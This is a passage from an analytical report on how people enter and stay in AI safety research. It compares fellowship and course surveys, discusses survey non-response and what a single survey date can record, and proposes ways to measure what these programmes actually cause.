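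Burnout and lapsed funding are harder to document than protest resignations, because people who resign in protest want others to know why, while someone who is exhausted may prefer to tell only a manager. Kidd has talked publicly about depression and long COVID, and one MATS alumnus wrote that short-term grants were too stressful. Both stayed in the field or kept trying to work in it, so their accounts are evidence of strain but not of how many people stop working in it.

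Grants create another kind of gap. Hobbhahn's grant paid for nine months of research, and he held other positions at the same time. A researcher with no other position could finish a similar grant in June, apply for another and start again in October, working unpaid or taking a temporary software job in between. Whether this counts as leaving the field and returning depends on the definition of leaving, and her publications might show no interruption.

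### What a single date can record

None of the surveys described so far reports how often people leave AI safety or come back. The retrospective surveys mostly could not reach people who had left permanently, and their published results don't include the dates of any gaps. BlueDot and MATS could find people who had left, but they mainly recorded what each person was doing at one later date.

Suppose 100 former fellows all work in AI safety, and each takes a four-month break every four years and then returns. In an average month, about eight would be away, so a survey would show 92 per cent retention. It would show the same figure if eight people had left permanently and the other 92 had never taken a break. Telling these cases apart would require contacting the same people at least twice, asking for the dates of each job and break, and continuing to try to reach those who had stopped replying.

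Even information about well-known researchers goes out of date. When UKTN reported Irving's appointment in February 2024, it described him as "currently" a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, though he says he had left the previous December. A survey that month could have listed him as working at a company, in government or out of work, depending on its source.

The podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed Nanda while Nanda was working independently, after leaving Anthropic and before joining DeepMind. In the introduction, Filan (2023) said that Nanda would probably have joined DeepMind by the time listeners heard the interview. In a count of researchers by employer, Nanda would have been independent on the day of the recording and a company employee a few weeks later.

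Programme profiles of the same person can disagree even when they appear on the same website. MATS's *Paul Christiano* describes Christiano as both executive director of the Alignment Research Center and a government adviser, while another MATS profile says he "previously ran" the centre. The first would place him in both a nonprofit and government, and the second only in government. CHAI still describes Shah as a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, while the podcast interviewer Wiblin introduces him as its head. Both descriptions give the same employer, so the discrepancy would affect a study of seniority but not one of moves between sectors.

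## How the recorded paths compare with the funnel

No source follows AI safety researchers from their first contact with the field to their present jobs, so testing the funnel requires combining several partial sources. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only outdated or unreliable material on many questions about the field's workforce. Most follow-ups of participants come from the programmes themselves, though Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is an exception.

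The table compares the main sources. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Source | People covered | Size and coverage | Earlier fields or degrees | Ages | Main people missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, 2020 survey | People whom a funder's advisers rated highly, in AI and other causes | 217 of 242 invited | 68% STEM; 39% with or working towards a doctorate | Median 20 at first contact | People unknown to effective altruists; people who had left |
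| *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 2023 survey | People doing, or likely to do, work on catastrophic risks | 329; response rate unknown | – | – | People who arrived after 2023 |
| Forum survey, 2024 | Self-described technical alignment researchers | About 125; response rate unknown | – | Most under 30 | Researchers who don't read LessWrong |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | Safety and ethics researchers, mainly from one conference | 93; response rate unknown | 68% with or working towards a doctorate | – | Many company and nonprofit staff |
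| First-person accounts, early 2020s and 2026 | People whom two authors chose | 20 | Technical or scientific for all 11 in the earlier set | – | Governance researchers; people who gave up |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Everyone offered a place | 342; staff looked for all of them in 2024 | – | – | The 108 applicants who got no offer |
| Arb Research | Participants in three AI Safety Camps | 101 traced | – | – | Entrants who don't publish |
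| MATS, 2024 survey | Alumni of the first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | Highest degree: 40% bachelor's, 40% master's, 20% PhD | – | The 85 who did not answer |
| MATS, 2025 survey | Alumni up to summer 2025 | 123 answers, of which the analysis covers 106 | – | – | Less successful or less engaged alumni |
| MATS, summer 2026 applications | Everyone who applied | About 2,200 | Degree figures unreliable | – | People who never applied |
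| LinkedIn dataset, 2025 | Participants in nine fellowships, past and present | 647, perhaps a third to a half of the total | – | – | People who don't list the fellowship |
| PIBBSS reviews, 2022–24 | Fellows from other disciplines | 50 | Philosophy, physics, neuroscience, biology and others | – | Career changers who did not join |

Where these sources record a field of study, it is usually technical or scientific, though most of the sources specifically sought people in technical work. Programmes seem mostly to receive people who are already interested in AI safety, and to change the direction of only a few. Four in five of BlueDot's newcomers already wanted a safety career when they applied. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 66 per cent of the students on that machine learning and safety programme had already read a book on AI safety.

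The doctorate figures exaggerate the real differences, because MATS's 20 per cent includes only completed PhDs and the three surveys used very different methods to select respondents.

Estimates of the share of people who work in AI safety after a programme differ just as much, from 36 per cent for BlueDot to about 80 per cent for MATS and the LinkedIn dataset. A selective fellowship should have a higher share than an introductory course, but the estimates also differ in how they count people who could not be traced, which can change the result a great deal.

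### People who did not answer

Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, about 56 (78 per cent) were doing alignment research. Another 85 did not answer. From the survey alone, the share among all 157 could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 were doing alignment research, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

Neither extreme is likely. If half of the 85 were doing alignment research, the overall share would be 63 per cent. Thirty-five respondents met the stricter standard of having a job or internship in alignment, for which the range is 22 to 76 per cent.

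The lower bound of 36 per cent happens to match BlueDot's result, so if MATS had counted every alumnus who didn't respond as outside the field, its fellowship would have looked no better than the introductory course. But an online search like BlueDot's would probably raise MATS's figure well above 36 per cent. After the 2024 survey, MATS said it was researching where every alumnus worked, since this information is usually public.

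The same arithmetic applies to the LinkedIn dataset. If it covers half of all alumni and 80 per cent of the alumni it covers are still in AI safety, the share for all alumni lies between 40 and 90 per cent. If it covers only a third, the range widens to 27–93 per cent. These bounds allow for missing alumni but not for mistakes about who counts as working in AI safety.

### The five expectations

People do not always go through the funnel's stages in order. After MATS, one alumnus went to ARENA and another joined AI Safety Camp, and eight of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 came from safety jobs or fellowships. No source gives the date of each stage for a whole group of researchers, so whether most people follow the usual order is untested. The LinkedIn dataset comes closest, but its published links between programmes combine moves in both directions.

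The second expectation is that most people at a late stage passed through the earlier ones. The evidence contradicts this for researchers who entered before about 2021, when BlueDot and MATS did not yet exist. However, seven of the eleven people in the Nonlinear interviews had been through smaller programmes at MIRI, CHAI or FHI. The expectation is untested for recent entrants. MATS tried to ask its 2026 applicants about earlier courses and programmes, but the faulty form spoiled the answers.

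The data MATS recorded suggest that earlier involvement has little effect on who gets in. According to MATS, even among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, the length of their involvement predicted the streams' choices only slightly better than chance. This finding is consistent with nearly all the successful applicants having taken a course, provided nearly all the unsuccessful ones had too.

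Contrary to the third expectation, people do not always move in one direction. About 10 per cent of each MATS cohort have done MATS before, and some people go from a safety job to a bootcamp. In the LinkedIn dataset, 11 per cent of fellows later did another fellowship, though some of them were moving to a more advanced one. How many people leave the field and later return has not been measured.

Some evidence supports early entry, but most of it is about first contact and early training. Only two of the sources in the table give any ages. In the 2020 survey, 9 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 16 or younger, according to Rose. About 85 per cent of the ML Safety Scholars were undergraduates, half of them in their first or second year. The forum survey is better evidence about entry because its respondents, who were mostly young, were already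 doing research.

Many technical researchers enter the field early, through student groups and forums, but the career changers at PIBBSS and MATS show that not everyone does. The share of late entrants is unknown.

The fifth expectation, that numbers fall at each stage, has the clearest support. BlueDot's course and MATS both show this pattern, and MATS calls its selection a funnel. Across the field, Zurek expected at least 2,000 fellows to finish in 2026, while McAleese's growth rates imply only about 300 new positions a year. But this was the easiest of the five expectations to meet, and we can infer little from it about how people reach the field.

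### Totals and individual careers

The funnel can still be useful for some purposes if it is read as a description of totals rather than a prediction about individuals. A funder deciding how many course places to pay for can work with average rates even if many people skip a stage or repeat one.

But this defence keeps only the fifth expectation, and falling totals are compatible with almost any set of careers. If 10,000 people took courses, 2,000 different people did fellowships, and 300 others got jobs, the numbers would fall at each stage even though nobody had moved from one to the next. Closing every course would then not reduce the number of researchers. The totals are useful to a funder only if changing the size of one stage changes how many people reach the next.

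University groups offer a way to test whether the student stage of the funnel leads people into the fellowship stage. 80,000 Hours says these groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers", so some universities lose them for reasons that have little to do with students' interest in AI. A researcher could compare the number of fellowship applications from those universities before and after the loss, and do the same for similar universities whose groups survived. If applications fell only where groups had collapsed, that would suggest the groups had been leading students to apply.

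One could defend the funnel more narrowly, as a description of how young people enter technical research but not of how governance researchers and career changers arrive. The first-person accounts fit this fairly well. Kaufman went from a student reading group to MATS and then to Redwood, while Weil came to AI safety as a law professor. But much of the evidence about young entrants comes from student groups and fellowships, so the funnel would look typical of young people even if many of them went straight into jobs.

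Employers could settle the question by asking everyone who started a safety research job in 2026 for their age, previous occupation, and the dates of any courses and fellowships. They would need to include people who transferred from other teams in the same company. If the narrower defence is right, most technical recruits under 30 will have taken a course and then a fellowship, and far fewer older recruits or governance researchers will have. Similar shares across these groups would count against it.

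### The inversion error

A funnel of totals also needs the share of people at each stage who reach the next, and readers can easily mistake other survey figures for this share. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 82 of 329 respondents (25 per cent) named a university group among their four main influences. Respondents were looking back, so this figure does not show that 25 per cent of group members enter the field.

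The share of members who enter the field is the number of entrants divided by the number of people who were ever members. The survey roughly indicates the number of entrants, but the total membership is missing. If, hypothetically, there had been 8,000 members, 82 entrants would be 1 per cent of them, and if there had been 800, they would be 10 per cent. The survey result would be 25 per cent in both cases.

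The figure of 82 is uncertain because some of those respondents were not yet in the field, and other group members may have entered the field without naming their group or receiving the survey.

An average for all groups would also hide large differences. Rose reports that in the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40 to 55 per cent of the credit respondents gave to all effective altruism groups. Gabriel Wu's story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* begins with seven to ten people meeting each week in a Harvard dining hall, so one future researcher would make up at least a tenth of that group.

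80,000 Hours claims that university groups can "drastically increase" the number of students who enter the field. This may be true of the best groups, but the 25 per cent figure is not evidence for it. Testing the claim would require comparing the rate at which group members enter the field with the rate for similar students who had no group to join.

### What people would have done otherwise

The same gap affects the programmes that did follow up their participants. BlueDot's before-and-after count doesn't separate out people who would have found a job anyway, so the course's cost per additional entrant is uncertain. The course cost roughly £440 per student, according to BlueDot, or about £150,000 for all 342. If it caused all 105 newcomers to enter the field, it spent about £1,400 on each. If it made the difference only for the 20 who had not previously planned a safety career, it spent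 about £7,500 on each.

Asking participants what made the difference gives weaker evidence than it seems. MATS reports that 78 per cent of its alumni in the 2024 survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines two very different degrees of confidence. In the same survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way into research. MATS is suitably cautious in its analysis of the 2025 survey, calling such answers "the alum's subjective view, not a controlled estimate".

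Some of the influence may also be on timing. Ten per cent of respondents in 2024 said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. A grantmaker quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but credits a grant and the GovAI fellowship with getting them there much faster. If a programme brings people into the field a year early, a comparison could show a large effect after 12 months and none after three years.

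Narrowly rejected applicants could provide the missing comparison group. They should be similar in ability and motivation to those narrowly accepted, particularly when selection is as imprecise as it seems to be at MATS. If, for example, 70 per cent of those narrowly accepted and 50 per cent of those narrowly rejected were in AI safety two years later, the 20-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on people near the cutoff.

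The choice of cutoff matters because passing one may give applicants only a chance of a place. MATS's central grading in 2026 sent roughly the top 600 applicants on to the streams. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, streams ranked about 19 per cent of those who advanced in the ordinary way and about 11 per cent of those who advanced because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. If one in ten people just above the grading cutoff became fellows and nobody below it did, a programme that raised a fellow's chance of a safety job by 30 percentage points would raise the share of people just above the cutoff with safety jobs by only 3 points.

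Comparing the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list with 63 who received offers would be a sharper test. If the true rates in the two groups were 50 and 70 per cent, a standard statistical calculation gives this test about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Combining two rounds of the same size would raise the chance to about nine in ten.

Even with enough people, such a study would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, but a fellowship may do most of its good through one or two exceptional people who go on to found organisations. Exceptional applicants, though, are also the most likely to succeed without it. The estimate would be more useful to MATS for deciding whether to add places than for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

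Rejected applicants also reapply, or go to ERA or ARENA instead, so the comparison would partly measure the advantage of MATS over the next best programme. It would also not show whether someone equally good would otherwise have got a fellow's job, which only employers could say.

No AI safety training programme appears to have published a comparison of this kind. The nearest attempt is Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), in which the organisers of an effective altruism conference in Australia compared 38 people who attended with 40 who did not. They surveyed both groups before the event and six months later, and found no significant effect on attitudes or behaviour.

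The sample was too small to support firm conclusions. One reader calculated that a study of that size would have about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed, and that raising the chance to 80 per cent would require about 200 people in each group. Attendees also already had more friends in the movement and went to more of its events than the comparison group. Accepted applicants who did not attend would have made a better comparison, but Fodor and Tidmarsh found too few of them.

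Political scientists got a better comparison when a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 meeting after the programme was settled, so papers went unpresented for a reason unrelated to their quality. In *The role of conferences on the pathway to academic impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used data on 29,142 articles to estimate that presenting a paper at the meeting made it five percentage points more likely to be cited within four years. A fellowship that had to cancel a round after sending out offers could make a similar comparison if it kept the list of people it had offered places.
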